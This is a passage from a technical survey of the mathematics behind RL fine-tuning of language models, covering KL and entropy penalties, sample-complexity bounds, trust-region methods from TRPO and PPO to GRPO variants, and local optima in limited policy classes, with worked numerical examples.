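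An entropy bonus helps in this example, but a KL penalty toward the starting policy may not. At a weight of 0.1, the optimum with the entropy bonus gives the best action a probability of 73%. With a KL penalty toward the unlucky start, the optimum itself favors the second-best action, giving it 65% and the best action 35%. In general, the entropy theorems apply to a KL penalty if we add β log π_ref(y) to the reward, but this term can be much larger in magnitude than a reward that runs from 0 to 1, which makes the constants in the bounds worse.

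When a task has many states, training must also visit the right ones. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues gave the first proof that the softmax policy gradient reaches a global optimum, but without a convergence rate. Their rates for related methods depend on a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there. They prove that methods using plain gradients can't avoid this dependence, even when the gradients are exact. Mei and colleagues likewise assume that training starts in every state with positive probability.

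Language models don't meet this condition. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Training starts from prompts and never from halfway through a good solution, so the coefficient is infinite. Treating a whole response as one action removes the problem, because every state is a prompt, but K becomes the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens, so a bound of 5K²/t is too large to be useful.

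The natural gradient has stronger guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues show that, without any penalty, it gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the number of states or actions. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of time steps that matter. In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) add an entropy bonus, so that the number of updates grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Their method needs about (1/(αβ)) log(1/ε) updates, where α is the learning rate (their η) and β is the penalty weight (their τ). They assume a tabular policy and exact values, but also show that bounded errors in the values only keep the final error from falling below a level proportional to their size.

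Cen and colleagues warn that this convergence is to the regularised optimum. To get within ε of the best unpenalised value, they set β proportional to ε, and at a fixed learning rate the step count goes back to roughly 1/ε. Raising the learning rate as β falls avoids this. In a problem with one state, a learning rate of 1/β reaches the regularised optimum exactly in one step. But that step is the Gibbs formula, which requires the reward of every possible response. The fast rate therefore depends partly on assuming that these rewards are known, and finding them is the hard part of the problem for a language model.

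### Networks and value errors

In a neural network, the logit gap for one question isn't a free parameter. Its gradient reaches the weights through the chain rule:

∂J/∂w = p(1 − p) [ Δ − β(θ − θ₀) ] ∂θ/∂w

In networks of any size, the gradient towards an unlikely answer is still small, and it still doesn't depend on β at the start of training. The convergence rates don't carry over, because an update for one prompt also changes the gaps for other prompts. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, can compensate for gradients that are small everywhere. It helps much less when a rare answer's gradient is added to much larger ones from easier prompts in the same batch. Developers also don't compute the full Fisher matrix for billions of weights, so the natural-gradient results describe an idealised version of their methods.

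*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) extends the exponential rate from tabular policies to policies whose logits are a linear function of fixed features. The guarantee holds only up to an error that depends on how well the features fit, and it needs extra conditions on the features and on which states the data cover. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Cen and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues (2019), whose visualisations suggested that entropy regularisation smooths the objective and permits larger learning rates. Those experiments used continuous-control tasks, in which a policy typically starts from random weights rather than from a pretrained model.

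Another argument for KL penalties is that they average out noise. Many RL algorithms estimate the value of each action, and the errors in these estimates change from round to round. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) analyses a penalty toward the previous policy, not toward a fixed reference. Each round multiplies the previous policy by an exponential of the new value estimates, so the policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far. Errors that vary around zero then tend to cancel. The performance bound therefore depends on the size of the average error rather than the accumulated sizes of the individual errors.

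A fixed reference gives a weaker form of averaging. The natural-gradient update for a KL-penalised objective with one state is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1 − αβ} π_ref(y)^{αβ} exp(α r̂_t(y))

where r̂_t is the reward estimate at step t. Each older estimate counts for a factor of 1 − αβ less than the next, so the policy averages over roughly the last 1/(αβ) estimates, or about 100 when α and β are both 0.1. If instead each step jumps straight to the current optimum (αβ = 1), only the latest estimate counts and nothing averages out.

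Averaging also helps only when errors cancel. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) gives an example where they do not, using 5-by-5 mazes in which a large positive error occurs every K steps and the estimates are otherwise exact. With a weak penalty for moving away from the previous policy, performance oscillated without converging, while a strong penalty led to the optimal policy but much more slowly. The paper therefore recommends varying the penalty so that it is strong only when errors are present.

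In deep RL, successive estimates often come from the same network and overlapping data, so their errors may be correlated. *StaQ* (2025) measured these errors in small environments such as Pendulum and MountainCar, where exact values can be computed. As training went on, the average of recent errors fell below the latest error, which supports the theory, at least in small problems. In RLHF, however, a reward model that overrates long answers does so in every round, so averaging leaves that error unchanged.

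### How many samples does learning need?

The discussion so far has covered how many steps the optimiser takes with known or estimated rewards. Learning the rewards also requires ratings, and a penalty can reduce the number needed. The two-answer case shows why.

If the learner's estimate of Δ is off by a small amount δ, the gap it aims for is off by δ/β. Its policy then falls short of the best penalised objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimum, or about p*(1 − p*)δ²/(2β). After n noisy ratings, δ is around 1/√n, so the loss is proportional to 1/(βn), and reducing it to ε takes about 1/(βε) ratings. An unpenalised learner picks whichever answer looks better. In the worst case, the true difference is about as large as the error and the learner picks wrongly. The loss is then about δ, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² ratings.

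Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved this for general sets of candidate reward functions. Their η is 1/β. Their algorithm has two stages:

- It samples about D²/β² responses from the reference policy, gets noisy ratings for them, and fits a reward function by least squares. It then computes the Gibbs policy for that function.
- It samples about 1/(βε) more responses from this intermediate policy, fits the reward function again on all the data, and returns the new Gibbs policy.

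Here D is a coverage coefficient for rewards. It limits how wrong a fitted reward function can be on any response when it fits well on the reference policy's responses. Both counts also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. In the second stage, coverage no longer multiplies the number of samples needed, because the samples come from a policy close to the target.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples, of order min(1/(βε), 1/ε²), for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accuracy of ε = 0.001 takes 10,000 samples at β = 0.1 but a million at β = 0.001, the same as without a penalty. Anyone who shrinks β toward ε to approach the unpenalised optimum therefore loses the penalty's advantage. The first stage also needs more samples, a million times D² instead of 100D². As with the natural gradient, the advantage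 is in the worst case. If right and wrong answers differ by a full point, a moderate β is accurate enough, but an unpenalised learner can also tell them apart from few ratings.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, later dropped the coverage condition assumed in earlier work. Their optimistic algorithm explores by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose reward is uncertain. They show that its *regret*, the total shortfall in the penalised objective over T rounds of learning, is at most of order (d/β) log T, where d measures how complex the set of reward functions is. Earlier bounds for the same setting grew with √T. The paper also extends the result to problems with several steps.

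As motivation, the 2025 paper points to how little data RL fine-tuning uses compared with deep RL in other domains. It cites a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which improved a lot with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. But models in other domains usually lack anything like a language model's pretraining, so pretraining alone could explain the difference. Separating its effect from the penalty's would require training the same starting model with and without a penalty.

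Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settled the rate for a standard multi-step setting, up to logarithmic factors. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the number of samples needed is of order

K H³ / ( ε max(ε, β) )

for small enough ε. The formula has the two regimes in one line: 1/(βε) when the required accuracy is finer than β, and 1/ε² when it is coarser. The best earlier guarantee had H⁵ in place of H³ in the first regime. In Liu's simulations, the error fell with the square root of the sample size until the sample reached about H³/β² per pair, and in direct proportion to the sample size after that.

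Liu also proves that the untrained reference policy's value on the penalised objective is always within H³/(8β) of the best possible value. The reference policy therefore meets any given accuracy requirement without any data if β is large enough.

None of these sample counts applies directly to a training run. The 2024 analysis assumes an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any estimated reward, so it counts ratings but not the work of optimising the policy. Liu assumes that the rewards are known and that the learner can sample the next state after any action in any state. When a language model writes a response, the next state is the old text plus one token, so there are no random transitions to learn, though there may be when an agent uses tools or talks to a user. The analysis by Zhao and colleagues fits RLHF best, where human ratings are expensive. With a verifiable reward,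 checking an answer is often easy, and the main difficulty is producing a correct one.

### When the reference makes training unstable

All of these results treat the reference as harmless, and in some settings it isn't. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn locomotion and hand manipulation. The reference is a neural network trained to imitate a small number of expert demonstrations. For each state it outputs a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the policy in training outputs another, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a single action dimension, the KL divergence between them is

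KL(π‖π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² )/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

The divergence becomes very large when σ₀ is small, because σ₀² is in the denominator. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the reference's. If σ₀ is also 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. If σ₀ is 0.01, it is about 1,300. The gradient of the penalty contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀² for a sampled action a, so it also grows a hundredfold, and it grows without bound as σ₀ approaches zero.

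Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ does collapse. The imitation network is trained only to fit the demonstrations, so its variance falls to almost zero in states that the expert never visited. The penalty then pulls the policy strongly toward the reference's actions in those states, even though the demonstrations don't cover them. Training became slow and unstable and ended with worse policies. A minimum value for σ₀ prevents the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward bad actions. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, worked. With this reference, KL-regularised training clearly outperformed the best existing methods on a range of these tasks.

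A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, which makes the numerical problem much milder. In the two-answer gradient, the penalty's pull is βp(1 − p)(θ − θ₀), which grows only with the log of how unlikely an answer is under the reference. If the policy gives even odds to an answer that the reference gives one time in a billion, θ − θ₀ is about 20.7, and at β = 0.1 the pull is about 0.5. That is about twice the pull of a full point of reward at the same odds, but far too small to make the gradient explode. A finite vocabulary does not solve the problem of misplaced confidence, because the penalty is the same whether the reference gives a token low probability for a good reason or because it was never trained on a similar prompt.

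## How do trust-region methods limit each update?

Trust-region methods keep each update small because a batch of responses becomes less reliable for guiding updates as the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch.

### Why old data mislead

The theory starts from the *performance difference lemma*, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit to Kakade and Langford. It uses the *advantage* A_old(s, a), the amount by which taking action a in state s beats the old policy's average from that state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The lemma then gives

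J(π) − J(π_old) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t A_old(s_t, y_t) ]

where J is the expected reward. The proof for text is short. Let V(s) be the old policy's expected reward from state s. Each token turns one state into the next, so its advantage is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). Over a whole response these differences cancel, leaving the final reward minus V at the prompt. Averaging over the new policy's responses gives the lemma.

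The expectation is over responses from the new policy, which the trainer has not yet sampled. The *surrogate objective* uses the old responses instead and corrects each token's probability with an importance ratio:

L(π) = J(π_old) + E_{y∼π_old} [ Σ_t ( π(y_t|s_t)/π_old(y_t|s_t) ) A_old(s_t, y_t) ]

The surrogate objective corrects for how the new policy chooses actions in each state, but not for how often it reaches that state. At π = π_old, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true objective, but it can be badly wrong when π is far from π_old.

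Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B, and earns a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one B. The policy picks B with the same probability q at both positions, so its true expected reward is 2q(1 − q). If the old policy has q = 0.1, the surrogate is 0.18 + 1.6(q − 0.1).

| q | Reward predicted by the surrogate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
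| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0 |

In the old data, nearly every B appears next to an A, so B looks like a good choice at both positions. A policy that always picks B never produces an A, so its reward falls to zero. The surrogate predicts 1.62 for this policy, more than the maximum reward. The error is exactly 2(q − 0.1)², so only small steps are fairly safe.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early remedy called *conservative policy iteration*. It finds a policy π′ that maximises the surrogate and then moves only a fraction α of the way there:

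π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π_old(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

They proved that the true reward falls below the surrogate's prediction by at most a constant times α². In the example, π′ always picks B, and the true gain from mixing is 1.44α − 1.62α². The gain is largest when α is about 0.44, which brings q to its optimal value of 0.5. An α above 0.89 lowers the true reward. Mixing is awkward with neural networks because each round adds another network to store and run.

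### The TRPO bound

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) extends this guarantee to any new policy, not just mixtures. Schulman and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C max_s KL( π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ), with C = 4 A_max γ/(1 − γ)²

L(π) is the new policy's reward as estimated from the old policy's data. The second term bounds the error in that estimate. It uses the largest KL divergence in any state because the average could be small even if the policy changed drastically in a state that the old policy rarely visits. A_max is the largest absolute advantage, which measures how much a single action can change the expected reward. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because the new policy can depart from the old one at any step, and each departure affects the steps that follow.

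In the proof, the two policies run side by side and choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement, so an error arises only if they disagree at least twice. If they disagree with probability at most α at each step, the error is of order α², and α² is never more than the KL divergence.

The right-hand side of the bound equals J(π_old) at π = π_old. If the advantages are exact, any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value has a higher true reward than π_old, so repeating the procedure never makes the policy worse.

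C is so large that the bound justifies only tiny updates. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600. The square-root rule for small KL budgets implies that K nats of divergence in every state can raise the surrogate by at most about 100√(2K). The guaranteed improvement is then largest at K ≈ 0.000003. Schulman and colleagues allowed 0.01 nats per update in their experiments, about 3,000 times as much.

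With no discounting the formula breaks down, because 1/(1 − γ) is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of up to T tokens:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − 2 R_max T(T − 1) D²

R_max is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest *total variation* (TV) distance in any state, where TV distance is the amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is reasonably tight in the two-token example, where it allows an error of 4D² and the true error is 2D², but it is much less useful for long responses. The surrogate can't predict a gain of more than 2R_max T D, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For a thousand-token response, the guarantee therefore requires an update that moves no more than about 0.1% of the probability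 in any state.

Qi and colleagues also give a bound that they call tighter for long responses. Its error term is 4R_max times the TV distance summed over a response. But the surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2R_max times the same sum, so this bound can limit the damage from a step but never guarantee an improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives a similar worst-case limit on the damage from TRPO's usual steps. These theorems explain what goes wrong when a step is too large, but developers choose step sizes by experiment.

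### The natural-gradient step and the line search

Schulman and colleagues made two changes to get a practical algorithm. They replaced the penalty with a hard limit δ, because a good penalty weight was hard to choose, and they replaced the maximum KL over states with the average. Each update then solves

maximise L(π_θ) subject to E_s[ KL( π_old(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s) ) ] ≤ δ

Near the old parameters, the surrogate is roughly linear, with gradient g. The KL divergence is roughly quadratic, ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where Δθ is the change in the parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix. The solution to this simpler problem is

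Δθ = √( 2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g) ) F⁻¹g

which is a natural-gradient step with its length set by the KL limit. F is too large to invert, so TRPO finds F⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of F with vectors. A line search then checks the proposed step using the actual surrogate and KL divergence, and shortens it if necessary.

The two-answer policy shows why the line search needs to check the true KL divergence. If the better answer has probability 1%, F is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and a limit of δ = 0.01 gives a step of 1.42 in the logit gap. The full step raises the answer's probability to 4.0%, but the true KL divergence is 0.017 nats, well over the limit. Half the step raises the probability to 2.0% with a divergence of 0.003 nats, which the line search accepts.

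Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with a natural-gradient method that used a fixed penalty weight instead of a fixed KL limit. Both methods did well on the two easier control tasks, but only TRPO learned to make simulated robots hop and walk forward. They could test the maximum-KL version only on a cart-and-pole balancing problem, where it learned somewhat more slowly but reached a similar result. The policies in these experiments had at most tens of thousands of parameters, and the extra computation is a serious obstacle for language models with billions.

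### What PPO's clipping does

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the KL limit with a rule that ordinary gradient descent can handle. Let ρ_t be the importance ratio of the sampled token and Â_t its estimated advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the average of

min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. A typical ε is 0.2.

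The table shows how a token's contribution to the objective changes with its probability, first with an advantage of +0.75 and then with −0.25. The old policy gave this token a probability of 0.30.

| New probability | Ratio | Value at +0.75 | Gradient | Value at −0.25 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.525 | up | −0.200 | none |
| 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.675 | up | −0.225 | down |
| 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.825 | up | −0.275 | down |
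| 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.900 | none | −0.325 | down |

Suppose PPO clips the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and a token had probability 0.3 when it was sampled. The token stops contributing a gradient once its probability rises above 0.36 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.24 if its advantage is negative. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains, so the optimiser can correct it. At the start of each batch, every ratio is 1 if the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step.

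Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it doesn't enforce a limit. The gradient has full strength up to the boundary, so one step can move the token's probability from 0.30 to 0.45. The gradient is then zero, and nothing in the objective pulls the probability back. Updates for other tokens can push it even further because they change the same weights. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) also notes that ratio clipping does not explicitly enforce a trust region.

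The probability ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, with a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. With ε = 0.2, the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, so only the first ratio is outside it. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence from the old policy is about 0.009 nats for the first change and 0.18 nats for the second. Clipping therefore permits a change that moves the policy 19 times as far in KL as the harmless one it stops.

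Clipping worked well in the original experiments. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested each method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best fixed KL penalty toward the previous policy averaged 0.72, and the best adaptive penalty, which doubled or halved its weight to keep KL near a target, averaged 0.74. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. The difference between training with and without a limit was far larger than the differences among the limits. Clipping at ε = 0.3 averaged 0.70, below both of the best KL penalties, so the ranking depends on tuning.

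### GRPO's group-relative advantage

PPO usually estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which predicts the expected reward from each state. Training a critic for a language model is costly and its predictions are often noisy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. It samples G responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

Â_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

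GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one response in four is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 turns the differences from the mean reward, +0.75 and −0.25, into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the differences are zero and the group provides no gradient. GRPO then applies PPO's clipping to the token probability ratios, so it shares PPO's weaknesses as a trust-region method.

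Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 0 and 1, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO weights a prompt by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the old policy's success rate. Without the division, the weight would be p(1 − p). A prompt that the policy gets right 1% of the time counts about 20% as much as one it gets right half the time with the division, and about 4% as much without it. In practice, the harder prompt usually provides no learning signal, because a group of eight responses contains no correct one 92% of the time. Some implementations, including the one Qi and colleagues use, subtract the mean but skip the division.

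### Different limits for language models

With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability, typically to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. If training pushes a token to the upper limit on every batch, the token takes 16 batches instead of 22 to go from 1% to above 50%. DAPO also changes other parts of the training method and removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so its results don't show the effect of asymmetric clipping alone.

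Qi and colleagues tested the two clipping limits more directly. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and removed one or both limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy's outputs varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but performance later fell as the outputs lost their variety. Removing both made training fast and stable. In this experiment at least, the lower limit slowed learning more than the upper one, contrary to the intuition behind DAPO's change.

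Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead clips one ratio for the whole response:

s(y) = ( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) )^{1/|y|}

The ratio s(y) is the geometric mean of the token ratios in the response y. The reward applies to the whole response, so it seems natural for the limit to do so too. In a thousand-token response, a single token whose probability rises a hundredfold changes s(y) by only about 0.5%, so one rare token can't trigger the limit. But when the limit applies, every token in the response loses its gradient. The clipping range must also be much narrower than for single tokens, because if s(y) could reach 1.2, the probability of a thousand-token response could rise by a factor of 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁹.

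Several 2026 methods measure the policy's change more directly. The method of Qi and colleagues, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but tests a divergence instead of a ratio. It drops a token's gradient only if the token has already moved in the direction the advantage favours and the policy's divergence from the sampler in that state exceeds δ. Comparing full distributions over a large vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore compares only the sampled token's probabilities:

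|π(y_t|s_t) − π_old(y_t|s_t)| ≤ δ

At δ = 0.15, the rare token that rises to 0.01 keeps its gradient, and the common one that falls to 0.80 loses it. This rule amounts to PPO clipping with ε replaced by δ/π_old(y_t|s_t). A token with an old probability of 1% may reach a ratio of 16, but one at 90% must stay between 0.83 and 1.17. *BandPO* (2026) also uses a limit on divergence to derive clipping ranges that depend on the token's probability.

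Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did, but importance-weighted training without a trust region collapsed, despite the very small learning rates typical of this kind of training. The smallest intervention they found that prevented the collapse was to block updates on wrong answers that had already lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking updates only when the drop reached 0.8 did not prevent the collapse.

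Part of the drift in these runs came from small numerical differences between the software that samples responses and the software that trains the model. The result therefore doesn't show that stale data alone would cause a collapse. In larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the raised upper limit and did better on two sets of competition problems. A version of DPPO that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about as well as one that tracked only the sampled token.

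DPPO still lets a token's gradient jump from full strength to zero at the boundary. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the jump with a gradual change. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

w_t = 1 ± |π(y_t|s_t) − π_old(y_t|s_t)|/δ

with a minus sign if the update moves the token away from its old probability and a plus sign if it moves it back. The weight falls to zero at the boundary and is negative beyond it, so the gradient pulls the token back.

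Across six training setups, DRPO matched or beat the best alternative. A variant that behaved like DPPO inside the boundary and like DRPO outside it did about as well as full DRPO, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling the policy back after it crosses the boundary. Standard forward KL and TV penalties did worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the penalties' gradients, which depend on ratios or switch abruptly even though the penalties measure divergence.

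The evidence that a trust region is always necessary is weaker here. Training without one did well in some of the six setups, though accuracy fell late in training in three. In the worst case, it fell from 25% to 17% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DRPO and DPPO may also differ in more than smoothness. Yao and colleagues report a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO. This can't be δ in the formula above, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. It may be the multiplier 1/(2δ) in their objective, in which case δ would be 0.04, a much tighter limit than DPPO's 0.15. The DPPO and DRPO papers share several authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

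*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position in a response. The performance difference lemma gives a reason to question this, because changing a token alters the state for every later token, so earlier changes affect more of the response. Qi and colleagues' error formula reflects this by multiplying each token's shift by how much the rest of the response has changed.

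### Where many small steps lead

All of these methods measure change from a recent policy, so none limits the total distance from the start. The Gibbs formula gives the total exactly in an idealised case. If each round finds the exact optimum with a penalty of weight β toward the previous policy, the exponents add, and k rounds lead to

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the Gibbs policy for a single penalty of weight β/k toward the starting policy. The procedure is a form of *mirror descent*, an optimisation method in which each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a divergence from the current point. Expected reward is already linear in the policy, so there is no approximation error.

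In the earlier example with β = 1, ten rounds raised the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99.6%. No round moved the policy more than 0.13 nats from the previous round's policy, but the final policy was 4.56 nats from the starting one. A larger β makes each step smaller, but for any β the policy eventually puts almost all its probability on the highest-reward responses. The number of rounds therefore also limits how far the policy moves from the start. Stopping after ten rounds at β = 1 gives the same policy as training to the optimum with a fixed-reference penalty of 0.1.

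Combining the two kinds of penalty changes the outcome. Let λ be the weight of the penalty toward the previous policy and β the weight of the penalty toward the original one. For two answers whose rewards differ by Δ, the logit gap θ after k rounds is

θ_k = θ_0 + (Δ/β) [ 1 − ( λ/(λ + β) )^k ]

The gap approaches θ_0 + Δ/β for every value of λ. This is the same optimum as with the reference penalty alone, so the trust region affects only how fast the gap approaches it.

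The β/k identity assumes that the reward stays fixed, the policy can represent any distribution and every round finds the exact optimum. It applies to whole responses, and Zhang shows that separate Gibbs steps for each token generally give a different policy, because the constants that normalise each token's distribution vary between responses. Real training learns only from the responses it samples, so it may never reinforce a very rare answer.

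## What happens when the policy must come from a limited class?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A neural network can't quite do that, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt, and a small add-on to a frozen model can do even less. A limited class can lose reward in two ways:

best of any policy − result of training = (best of any policy − best in class) + (best in class − result of training)

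The first bracket is the *approximation loss*, which training cannot reduce. The second is the *optimisation loss*, which arises when training is unstable, stops too early or reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change within the class improves). A larger class can reduce the approximation loss but sometimes increases the optimisation loss.

### A trap with one parameter

In the earlier two-token example, an output earns the reward if it has exactly one B, and both positions share one probability of B. This example has only approximation loss. Gradient ascent easily finds the best shared probability, but that earns only 0.5 on average. A policy that could use a different probability at each position would write AB every time and earn 1.

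A change of rewards gives the opposite case. Suppose the policy makes two successive choices and picks option 1 with the same probability p each time. The pair (1,1) pays 1, the pair (0,0) pays 0.6 and mixed pairs pay nothing, so

J(p) = p² + 0.6(1 − p)²

dJ/dp = 3.2p − 1.2

The class contains the best possible policy, p = 1, so the approximation loss is zero. But the derivative is negative below p = 0.375, so gradient ascent from any start below that point leads to p = 0, where the reward is 0.6 and the optimisation loss is 0.4. At p = 0.3, for example, choosing 1 earns a reward only if the other choice is also 1, so its expected reward is 0.3. Choosing 0 has a higher expected reward, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, because the other choice is usually 0.

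The trap disappears if the second choice can depend on the first. Such a policy, initialized at 0.3 everywhere, learns to follow a 1 with a 1. Once it does so more than 60% of the time, choosing 1 first gives a higher expected reward than choosing 0 first.

A KL penalty toward the starting policy doesn't help. With β = 0.1 and a reference at p = 0.3, the derivative becomes

3.2p − 1.2 − 0.2 [ log( p/(1 − p) ) − log( 0.3/0.7 ) ]

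The factor is 0.2 because there are two choices. At the reference policy, the bracketed term is zero, so the derivative is −0.24 with or without the penalty, and training lowers p to about 0.001.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, p = 0.3 | 0.384 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Worse optimum, p ≈ 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.70 | 0.529 |
| Better optimum, p ≈ 0.9999 | 1.000 | 2.41 | 0.759 |
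| Gibbs policy, outside the class | 0.964 | 1.95 | 0.769 |

The trap lowers the penalised objective by 0.230, while the class's inability to express the Gibbs policy lowers it by only 0.010. The penalty also makes the trap wider, since a run must now start above p ≈ 0.404 to reach the better optimum. A penalty of β = 0.4 removes the trap, but it also removes the better optimum, leaving only one at p ≈ 0.15, with an expected reward of 0.46. Natural gradients and trust regions don't help either, because with a single parameter they change the length of a step but not its direction.

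### When is a stationary point good?

*Global Optimality Guarantees for Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives conditions under which every stationary point, meaning a policy at which the gradient is zero, is globally optimal. The main condition is that the policy class is *closed under policy improvement*. This means that for every policy in the class, the class also contains a policy that chooses the best action in each state, assuming the original policy takes over afterwards. The theorem also requires that the improvement step has no suboptimal stationary points of its own, and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training.

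The shared-probability class isn't closed. Starting from p = 0.3, the improved policy picks 0 first and then repeats whatever the first choice was. The class can't express that repetition because it uses the same probability for both choices. The tabular softmax policies in the earlier convergence results avoid this problem because they can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely.

Agarwal and colleagues also analyze policy classes that are only roughly adequate. In their analysis, each natural-gradient update fits a linear function of the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities to the actions' advantages. The *approximation error* is the smallest mean squared error of such a fit on the states and actions in the training distribution. The *transfer error* is the error of the same fit on the states that a better policy would visit. Their bound on the final shortfall has one term that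 shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, and others that grow with the square roots of the transfer error and the sampling error.

The shared-probability example shows why the two errors can differ. With one parameter, the fit must use the same number in every state for how much better option 1 is than option 0. Near p = 0, nearly all the data come from first choices and from second choices that follow a 0. Option 1 is about 0.6 worse in both cases, so a value of −0.6 brings the approximation error close to zero. After a first choice of 1, however, option 1 is 1 point better. The best policy always passes through that state, so the transfer error is large. The current policy's data would not alert a developer to the problem, and measuring the transfer error directly requires knowing which states a better policy would visit.

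### Same target, different policies

Several training objectives have the Gibbs policy π* as their optimum when the policy class is unrestricted. If the class does not contain π*, their optima within the class can differ, because each objective measures the mismatch with π* differently.

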